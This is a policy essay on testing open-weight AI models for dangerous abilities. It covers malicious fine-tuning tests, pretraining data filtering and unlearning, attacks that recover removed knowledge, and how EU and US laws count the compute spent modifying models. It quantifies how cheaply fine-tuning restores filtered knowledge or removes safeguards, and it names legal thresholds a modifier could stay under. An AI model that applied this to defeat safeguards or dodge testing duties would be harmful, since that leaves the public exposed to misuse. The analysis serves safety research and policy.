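Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study of Inkling seems to have been less ambitious than OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants", which the company used to estimate what the model could do without safeguards, but it does not mention training the model in biology or hacking. Testing such variants can reveal abilities that Inkling already had, but not what a customer could train it to do.

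This omission is important because the company promotes the model as something to build on. The blogger Simon Willison quotes the company's description of Inkling as "a good open-weights base for customization", partly because people can fine-tune it on Tinker. Running the uncompressed weights takes at least eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, but Tinker customers don't have to find that hardware themselves.

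Nothing suggests that Thinking Machines was trying to avoid a safety test. Tinker already worked with other companies' open models, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it had added Kimi K2 in December 2025. But a company that publishes a model and also sells a service for fine-tuning it knows a good deal about what its customers could do, and could use the same tools to run its worst-case test. It can also inspect the data that customers send to Tinker. Thinking Machines lists hosted fine-tuning as one possible stage before a fully open release, which would give it time to learn from that data. But it offered hosted fine-tuning of Inkling and the model's weights at the same time, so a customer whom Tinker turned away could download the weights instead.

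The company released a smaller version two weeks later, after the same kinds of test had led to the same conclusion. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists its score on a standard programming test as 80.2%, against 77.6% for the original, which has more than three times as many parameters. In compressed form, the smaller version runs on a single B300. The hardware needed for a given level of programming ability therefore fell sharply between the company's two summer releases.

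### The November 2026 framework and other developers

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* contains the fullest published advice on such tests. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai, a developer whose own models need these tests. The framework recommends that developers do worst-case fine-tuning before release and give auditors full access to a model's weights and internal states, because auditors who can only send prompts can't tamper with the model. It also covers other ways of changing a model, such as merging it with another model or removing parts of it.

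Under the framework, developers should retest a model after a material change in training data, post-training methods, tools or the form of release. GLM-5.3 would have needed new tests under this rule even though it had the same base model as GLM-5.2. The rule would be less useful when an outsider discovers a better training recipe, since the developer has changed nothing and can't recall the weights.

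Under the framework, models that exceed the best closed models get the most intensive testing, models that match them get standardised tests, and models well below them get lighter checks. A developer could try to exploit this by publishing an unfinished model that looks weak. The framework partly guards against this because, under its guidance, developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. This works only if someone fine-tunes the model before deciding that it needs only light checks.

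The framework gives Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.ai let selected security partners try the model first, then widened access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The framework does not specify whether those evaluations included malicious fine-tuning.

A limited search found no published test by Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Mistral or Amazon that was comparable to OpenAI's. They may run such tests privately. Outside researchers sometimes do part of this testing, but usually after the weights are public. In April 2026, a group from several institutions reported a fine-tuning experiment on Kimi K2.5 that cost less than $500 in computing, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. That is less than a two-thousandth of the budget OpenAI assumed.

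Government testers don't always try to bring out a model's full abilities. When AISI measured the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it used no special methods to draw out more ability, and it cautioned that its results probably slightly underestimated what the models could do.

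## Models trained with dangerous knowledge left out

OpenAI trained gpt-oss first and then tried to make it more dangerous. Some developers act earlier, by removing dangerous text from the training data so that the model never learns it. Such a model is unfinished, because other people could find the missing material and train the model on it, but its developer left it that way for safety. A testing rule that treated every unfinished model as suspect would discourage developers from removing dangerous text, which is one of the more promising protections for open-weight models.

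### How filtering works

A language model learns most of its factual knowledge during pre-training. Training it later to refuse harmful questions usually leaves that knowledge in the weights, but a model that was never trained on the dangerous material has no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to extract.

The difficulty is choosing what to remove. Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents in many languages, so software has to sort them. Making the filter stricter catches more dangerous documents but also removes more ordinary science. Casper and colleagues add that a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again.

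Two teams published results on models trained without dangerous knowledge in August 2025. One of them, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained new models without it. The filtering had a modest effect on a test of harmful knowledge, cutting the models' lead over random guessing by a third. The models kept their useful abilities.

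### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The other paper, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), also tested how well the gap in knowledge lasted. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using all the data for one model and filtered versions for the others.

The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training set. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to remove. It used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist flagged,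 about 8% of the documents in the main training phase.

The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions whose answers are harmless in themselves but related to knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could get right from the answer options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

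These models were weak even for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original biology test. The experiment can't show whether a leading model would lose as little general ability from filtering, or whether it could work out the missing facts from the rest of its scientific knowledge.

### How much further training the models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by training the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (each one an adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after training could withstand. The main such protection was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own internal processing of harmful material.

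The tenfold figure compares the amounts of further training needed to restore scores on the biology questions, not the difficulty of making a weapon.

Filtering also held up better under fine-tuning with no harmful intent. When the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not rise. This is useful because most people who fine-tune an open-weight model are adapting it to a harmless task and won't check what else has changed.

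Developers can also try unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that even the best methods designed to resist tampering hold for only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them, although their designers often report that the methods withstand thousands of training examples.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove harmless knowledge, such as capital cities and the programming language Perl, from models with up to 8 billion parameters. No method durably removed the target knowledge while leaving related skills intact. Some models that refused to name a capital could still recognise it in a list. In the cleanest Perl experiments, eight training examples restored at least half of the lost skill.

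The 10,000 steps for filtering and the several hundred for unlearning are not quite comparable, because outside teams had attacked the unlearning methods, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested their own filter. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later re-examined two of the Deep Ignorance models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse, so a count of training steps does not prove that a model is resistant. Filtering probably still removes knowledge more thoroughly than unlearning does, but the tenfold figure now looks less certain.

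Developers may be able to strengthen filtering by also suppressing the unwanted knowledge during pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this combination in *DETER*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To match an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much further training on medical text as a model protected by filtering alone. Their model is small, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a leading one.

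### What a filtered model can still do

A filtered model can use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models answered the questions well if they could read the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so the two protections worked better together. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the text.

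It is unclear how much an attacker gains by giving a filtered model a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could simply read it. Casper and colleagues note that experts are better than novices at finding technical answers online, and suspect the same is true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one with the same tool. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

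Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts from a few documents to answer a hard biology question, but not to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

Hacking may be harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology, because defence and attack require so much of the same knowledge. A developer who removed everything useful for attacks might end up with a model that is bad at programming.

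OpenAI's experience gives reason for caution about relying on filters. According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found a version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. O'Brien found this hard to reconcile with the other two teams' positive results. The difference could be due to the size of the model, the quality of the filter or the way each team tested, but developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to tell. O'Brien and colleagues list several leading companies that say they filter harmful text, but none had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed or how it checked the result.

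### Evo 2 and other biological models

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, can predict how a sequence continues and help researchers study the effects of mutations. Its developers deliberately trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi.

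Leaving a whole class of viruses out of the training data is simpler than filtering text by topic, because biologists already label sequences by the organism they come from. But related organisms share biology, so a model may learn something about the missing viruses from the sequences that remain.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses Evo 2 as its main test case for how well such an exclusion continues to limit a model's abilities. The tests measure more than one kind of ability before and after further work on the model. For example, a model might remain poor at continuing a viral sequence but become better at predicting a mutation's effects.

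*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of protein models' training data reduced the models' performance on viral tasks, but that the loss was almost fully recoverable. On one measure, which compares a model's rankings with laboratory results, the recovered model scored within 0.001 of an unfiltered one. Larger models needed more computation to recover.

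The study therefore supports filtering as a way to delay misuse of biological models, but not to prevent it permanently. How long the delay lasts depends on how much the missing data and the computation cost.

### Attempts to separate dangerous ability from general ability

Filtering is worthwhile only if a model can be very capable without being dangerous. Thinking Machines, the developer of Inkling, hypothesizes that this may be possible in biology, because much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, such as which conditions worked, and a model learns these from particular documents. The company relies on other teams' filtering results, including Deep Ignorance, and has not reported its own experiments on the question.

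Thinking Machines also raises the main objection, that a model with good general reasoning might work out what the filter removed. Someone replying to O'Brien's post argued more bluntly that a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge can't be very smart. The objection is strongest for theory and weaker for facts that scientists could learn only by experiment. As models improve, though, they may need fewer of those facts.

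Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. Among other questions, the company wants them to study whether fine-tuning can improve defensive cybersecurity skills, such as detecting attacks, while barely improving offensive ones.

Meanwhile, Thinking Machines relies on testing and staged release. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced in November that customers could use the new model through Tinker immediately, but the company would publish the weights only after outside safety tests, which it expected to finish the following week.

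Another approach keeps the dangerous knowledge but confines it to particular modules, which a developer can switch on or off. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. A company could then train a single model and switch on its virology knowledge only for vetted virologists.

Anthropic, which took part in the work, has not tried the method on a leading model or applied it to Claude. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which only indirectly indicates what they could do in practice. Anthropic also warns that some abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

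### How to measure completion cost

Proud and Fram observe that an attacker with enough computing power could always train a new model from scratch, so a developer can only raise the cost of recovering the omitted knowledge. Researchers who study filtering therefore already try to measure something close to completion cost.

In the notation used for OpenAI's test, completion cost is the smallest budget B for which the highest achievable ability, A(B, t), reaches the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60, and a model scores 55 after $20,000 of work and 62 after $50,000. Its completion cost is then between those two amounts, or lower if a better team could do the same work for less.

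The studies use several measures, none of which covers the whole cost:

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Adjustments to the weights | Depends on how much data each step uses |
| Tokens | Text the model reads during further training | Ignores the size of the model and the quality of the text |
| Operations | Computing work | Leaves out data and skill |
| Compute penalty | Ability missing at release, expressed as lost training | Doesn't show what it costs to put the ability back |
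| Money | Computing, data and wages | Prices change, and expertise is hard to price |

A model's error in predicting text falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later, so the same improvement can take little computation or a great deal. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) therefore expresses the effect of filtering as a compute penalty, based on how much computation an unfiltered model would need to perform as well as the filtered one. If an unfiltered model could match the filtered one with a tenth of the computation, filtering has in effect wasted 90% of the training on that subject.

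*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens from the training data, where other filters remove whole documents. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the paper reports a 7,000-fold slowdown in learning medicine, and it finds that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Someone who has good data on the missing subject may still be able to fill the gap much faster than the original training would have, so the figure doesn't mean that completing the model costs 7,000 times as much.

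The Deep Ignorance attack trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens. Researchers usually estimate training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 1.3×10^19 operations for the attack, or roughly 1/1,800 of the model's original training. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors. At the $3 per processor-hour assumed for the invented release, those 34 processor-hours would cost $102.

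The models resisted this attack, so $102 is not what it would cost to complete them. But at that price, computing is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a model of this size. O'Brien and colleagues likewise note that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost.

They expect data to be the bottleneck. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that a good dataset for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. A dangerous dataset might be harder to make than their harmless substitute. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data would be a serious obstacle. Nobody has measured how a dataset's cost relates to how well a model learns a dangerous skill from it.

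### Two releases with identical weights

Suppose two developers publish identical filtered models. Completing either one takes $1,000 of computing and a dataset that would cost an outsider $40,000 to assemble. The first developer keeps the removed material private, while the second publishes it as a research collection on the same day as the model.

The two models' weights would get the same score on any test, even one in which testers fine-tune them with their own data. Yet the first model costs $41,000 to complete and the second costs $1,000. A regulator could detect the difference by measuring the cost of completing each model using everything its developer supplies.

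Like the first developer, O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but held back the documents they had removed. They also published the unfiltered model. If the removed knowledge had been dangerous, this would have defeated the purpose of filtering, since nobody would need to complete the filtered model. But the knowledge was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and stronger models were already available.

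The comparison is less clear when the missing material is already public. If anyone could assemble the dataset in an afternoon, the second developer would save buyers little work by publishing it. The filter would also provide little protection, because the first developer's model would be nearly as easy to complete as the second's.

As with OpenAI's test, a failed attempt to complete a model is weaker evidence than a successful one, so a developer who wants to record a high completion cost could hire mediocre testers.

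Modules could greatly widen the gap between the two developers. A developer might publish a model with its dangerous module removed, and the model could legitimately pass every test. If the developer or a thief later released the module, and it still fitted the published weights, buyers might only have to download it, without training anything.

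## How EU and US AI laws count the work of finishing a model

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to measure the work needed to finish a model by the number of computing operations. The European Union, California and New York use this number to decide which developers have safety duties, and the EU also uses it to decide when someone who changes another company's model becomes responsible for the result. The laws differ on whose operations count, which matters when one company starts a model and another finishes it.

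### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

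A model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider, usually the developer, must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk.

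A provider whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones. This could help the developer of an unfinished model, which may score poorly on tests at release. The guidelines partly guard against this by saying that providers should report the abilities they anticipate as well as those the model has reached, and that the Commission considers how far the training exceeded the threshold. A provider whose rebuttal succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. But the provider itself forecasts the anticipated abilities, and the guidelines don't mention what third parties might add to the model.

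### When a model's life cycle begins and ends

Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins when the developer starts the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the provider's own later training never creates a new model. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the life cycle, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions.

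A developer therefore can't test an early version, finish the model itself and treat the finished model as exempt from the duty that applied to the early one. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the two would count as earlier and later stages of one model. If that model were on the EU market and above the threshold, Z.ai would have to keep assessing it as post-training raised its hacking ability.

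Work that someone else does on the developer's behalf also counts as the developer's own, but the regulator has to show that the two had an arrangement. The same is true when one company sells a gun blank and another sells the jig for finishing it.

Fine-tuning services are harder to classify. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment of whether the original provider or the customer has modified the model, and suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. If a company fine-tunes its own model for customers and keeps the weights on its machines, it may count as the modifier. The customers' training would then be part of the company's model, and the company would have to assess the risks.

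### The one-third test

Anyone else who changes a model is a downstream modifier. The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The limit is relative because fine-tuning a large model takes more computation than fine-tuning a small one on the same data, so a fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify large models. But a relative limit also allows more unregulated work on the largest models. If the original model took 9×10^25 operations, a modifier can add up to 3×10^25 without becoming a provider. That is three times the amount at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

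If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 for any other general-purpose model. A developer can therefore spare its customers from regulation by publishing its training figure. For example, a modifier who knows that the original model took 9×10^25 operations to train can use nine times as much computation before reaching the limit as one who doesn't.

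A modifier who passes the limit on an ordinary model has to document only the modification. On a model with systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full duties, including evaluation and notifying the European Commission. The Commission expects few people to reach the limit at present, and its *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

The guidelines don't directly settle who is responsible for smaller modifications. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider seems to be responsible, even if it had nothing to do with the change. This doesn't apply if the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name or trademark. The Commission's reasoning supports the inference. The Commission makes those who carry out large modifications responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee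 how such changes will affect the systemic risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

It is also unclear whether the one-third figure is decisive. The FAQ treats it as the test, but Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, describes it as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment. If the blog is right, the Commission could argue that a modification that used very little compute was significant because it added a dangerous ability. That approach would fit the general principle better than the one-third figure does, but a modifier who relied on the FAQ could fairly complain about a lack of warning.

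Neither reading would help much with a buyer who completes a model at home and keeps it for criminal use. The Act's duties apply to providers that place models on the market in the course of a commercial activity, and this buyer does not supply the model to anyone.

### What the Code of Practice asks testers to add

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission checks whether companies that signed the code follow it. Other companies must show that they comply by other adequate means, and may get more requests for information and access to their models.

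The code's safety and security chapter asks developers to draw out a model's abilities as fully as current methods allow. Evaluators may need to give the model more computing time per question, better scaffolding and tools, or further training. Their methods should at least match those available to the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and should also match the expected conditions of use, such as the tools customers are likely to connect to the model.

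The chapter also calls for a safety margin between the risk a developer measures and the risk it will accept. The margin should allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that don't reveal everything, and safeguards that people remove. Davidson and colleagues recommended a similar buffer in 2023.

This comes closer than any other rule now in use to testing what a model could become. If applied honestly, it would cover the hypothetical release. A misuser could download the dataset and script that come with that model, so evaluators matching the misuser's methods would have to train the model with them. But the code doesn't specify a budget for this work. A developer could assume a poorly equipped misuser, give the evaluators few resources and still report that it had matched the relevant threat.

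### What the EU enforces in late 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

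An EU law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and policing, to December 2027 or later, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the powers over general-purpose models.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, a few weeks after several security incidents at large AI companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in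 November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

These steps concerned leading developers, and none of the reports describes the Commission applying the one-third test to a modifier. The Commission may not have enough staff to look for such modifiers. The enforcement team announced in July has 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

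### Derivative models in California's vetoed bill

California's legislature tried to deal with modified models in SB 1047, a bill it passed in August 2024. The final version would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also defined a "covered model derivative", which could be any of these:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy changed after training in some way other than fine-tuning;
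- a copy fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations;
- a copy combined with other software.

Someone who used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Responsibility for smaller changes would have stayed with the original developer. This division is much like the EU's, except that its limit is fixed. For an original that took 9×10^25 operations, the EU test also gives a limit of 3×10^25.

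SB 1047 was unusually direct in requiring developers' testing procedures to evaluate both the model and its derivatives for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. A developer who tested only the published weights would not have complied. An earlier version, summarised in a California Assembly analysis, would also have had a new Frontier Model Division oversee the risk assessments. Technology trade associations and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

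The bill would still have missed an unfinished model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because a derivative had to come from a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### California's SB 53 and who "the developer" is

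A year later Newsom signed a less demanding law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It applies to "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model.

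Some summaries of California's SB 53 don't say who must do the later work for it to count. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes any subsequent modifications "applied to the model", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the count as cumulative. A reader of either could conclude that the law adds up everyone's training. The statute's wording is narrower, covering only modifications that the developer applies and not work by an unrelated party.

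The definition of a "frontier developer" narrows coverage further, to a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, each company counts only its own operations, so a company that plans to pass 10^26 operations itself is covered from the start of training, but one that stops early and expects its customers to continue is not.

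The law's duties depend on the developer's size. A large frontier developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million including its affiliates, must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The law doesn't prescribe a test, so the developer's framework determines whether anyone fine-tunes the model before testing it. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

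SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify, copy or combine with other software. But the definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a developer could try to use that exclusion when it hands an unfinished model to a partner. The law also counts affiliates' revenue but doesn't expressly count their computing, so a company might argue that a sister company did the final training. A court could reject that argument as a sham, but the EU's rule on work done on the provider's behalf deals with it more clearly.

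### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models distilled from one of these if the computing cost more than $5 million, so it would have applied to one inexpensive way of passing on a large model's abilities. The EU's guidelines, by contrast, don't count the computation used to train the larger model toward the distilled model's total.

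The New York bill also required large developers to describe how they tested whether people could modify the model, or combine it with other software, in ways that increased the risk. To answer seriously, a developer would have had to address the possibility of someone else completing the model. The bill's liability provision was narrower than California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That could be difficult to show if someone else had decided to complete the model.

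Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow California's law more closely. It is due to take effect in January 2027. If the final version uses California's wording for counting operations, each company will count only its own, as in California.

### Voluntary access, audits and a proposed federal ban

No US federal statute requires safety tests before a model's release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that licensing now exists in practice, after the export directive that made Anthropic withdraw two models and the government's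 request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6.

Government testers would examine whatever model the company provides. Thirty days might be enough for them to fine-tune it as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration would not disclose how the framework works.

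The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is another set of voluntary commitments, so a developer that wanted to avoid testing could decline to sign. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors will apparently examine how a company manages risk, so whether they ask about completion depends on the standards.

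Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter bill. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law.

A ban on traits is harder to avoid by splitting up the training, because it depends on what a system is like, not on who trained it. But it would be hard to decide whether an unfinished model already has a trait that someone else could add. Under a strict reading, the ban would not cover the model until a buyer finished it, while a broad reading could cover almost any capable base model. Justice Thomas similarly feared that a gun law based on ease of conversion could cover ordinary rifles.

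### The invented release under these laws

In the invented release, the buyer uses 2,560 processor-hours to complete a model that took 9×10^25 operations. At about 4×10^14 operations a second, a more realistic speed than the generous one assumed earlier, that comes to:

2,560 × 3,600 × 4×10^14 ≈ 3.7×10^21 operations

The EU's one-third limit for this model is 3×10^25 operations, about 8,100 times what the buyer uses. At $3 per processor-hour, reaching it would cost the buyer about $62 million instead of $7,680. The lower limit, for modifiers who can't estimate how many operations the original training used, is still about 900 times what the buyer uses.

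The buyer therefore has no duty to test in Europe. The developer does, but only because training its model had already taken well over 10^25 operations before release, not because of the work of completing it. If the developer follows the code, it should test the model after training it with the kit.

In California and New York, nobody has to test the model, because the developer used fewer than 10^26 operations and the buyer's work raises the total by only about 0.004%.

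### A buyer who takes the total past 10^26

In another case, the developer again stops at 9×10^25 operations, but the buyer is a company that adds 2×10^25. That would cost about $42 million at the same prices, and the total comes to 1.1×10^26.

In Europe, the buyer has added 22% of the original computation, which is below the one-third threshold. On Orrick's reading, the original developer remains responsible unless the buyer markets the model under its own name. The buyer also becomes a provider if it can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, because a lower limit then applies, and the buyer's 2×10^25 operations are six times that limit.

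Under California's law, the completed model may be a frontier model, because the buyer modified an earlier foundation model and its 2×10^25 operations may be added to those of the original run. But the law places duties only on frontier developers, and neither company seems to be one, because neither has itself used 10^26 operations. If the original company had done the last part of the training itself, it would have had a full set of duties for the same weights.

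A court might avoid this by deciding that building on the original training means the buyer "has used" it. Even then, a buyer with less than $500 million in annual revenue would only have to publish the basic facts about its model, not assess catastrophic risk.

The table shows who would have to test in each case. "Nobody" means that the rule gives no one a legal duty to test.

| Rule | What is tested or examined | Invented release | Buyer adds 2×10^25 |
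|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model throughout its life cycle | The developer | Usually the developer, sometimes the buyer |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The model and its derivatives | Nobody | Probably nobody |
| SB 53 | The frontier model, by the developer's own methods | Nobody | Probably nobody |
| RAISE Act | The frontier model | Nobody | Probably nobody |
| June 2026 order | A model that the company offers before release | Nobody | Nobody |
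| White House accord | The company's internal controls | Nobody | Nobody |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Whether a system has a banned trait | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition |

The EU has a similar gap at its threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer stops at 9×10^24 operations and a buyer adds 2×10^24. The total exceeds the threshold, but the developer never reached it, and the buyer added less than one third of the original compute. Neither company has to evaluate the model for systemic risk unless the Commission designates the model based on its abilities or impact. California has no similar power to cover models below its threshold.

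### Why lawmakers count operations

Because a company plans its computing before a large training run, counting operations lets it know in advance whether it will pass a threshold. The EU requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will. A single number also avoids most of the vagueness that Judge O'Connor found in ATF's eight factors. A Commission spokesperson called the test for general-purpose models fairly straightforward, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

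It also spares small developers and people who make harmless modifications. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, far too many for a regulator to test one by one.

The computation count is only approximate. Providers in the EU may estimate their computation to within 30%, so an honest estimate of 9×10^24 could describe a model that took 1.17×10^25 and should have been above the threshold. Outsiders have more trouble estimating computation. The Stack cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be. Developers can also legitimately reduce the count. The EU guidelines normally include the computation used to generate artificial training data, but not if the data is public, and the 2025 American rule on model weights has the same exception.

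A more serious objection is that dangerous changes can take very little computation. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that removing a model's safeguards takes so little that it never reaches the EU's limit for modifiers. It cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a hosted OpenAI model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

That experiment concerned refusals, not missing abilities. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still requires substantial computing and expertise, so well-resourced groups pose the greatest risk of misuse. But even they could stay below the limit. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. At the prices in the invented release, the top of that range, just under $10 million, would buy about 4.8×10^24 operations. That is less than a sixth of what a modifier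 may add to a model trained with 9×10^25 operations.

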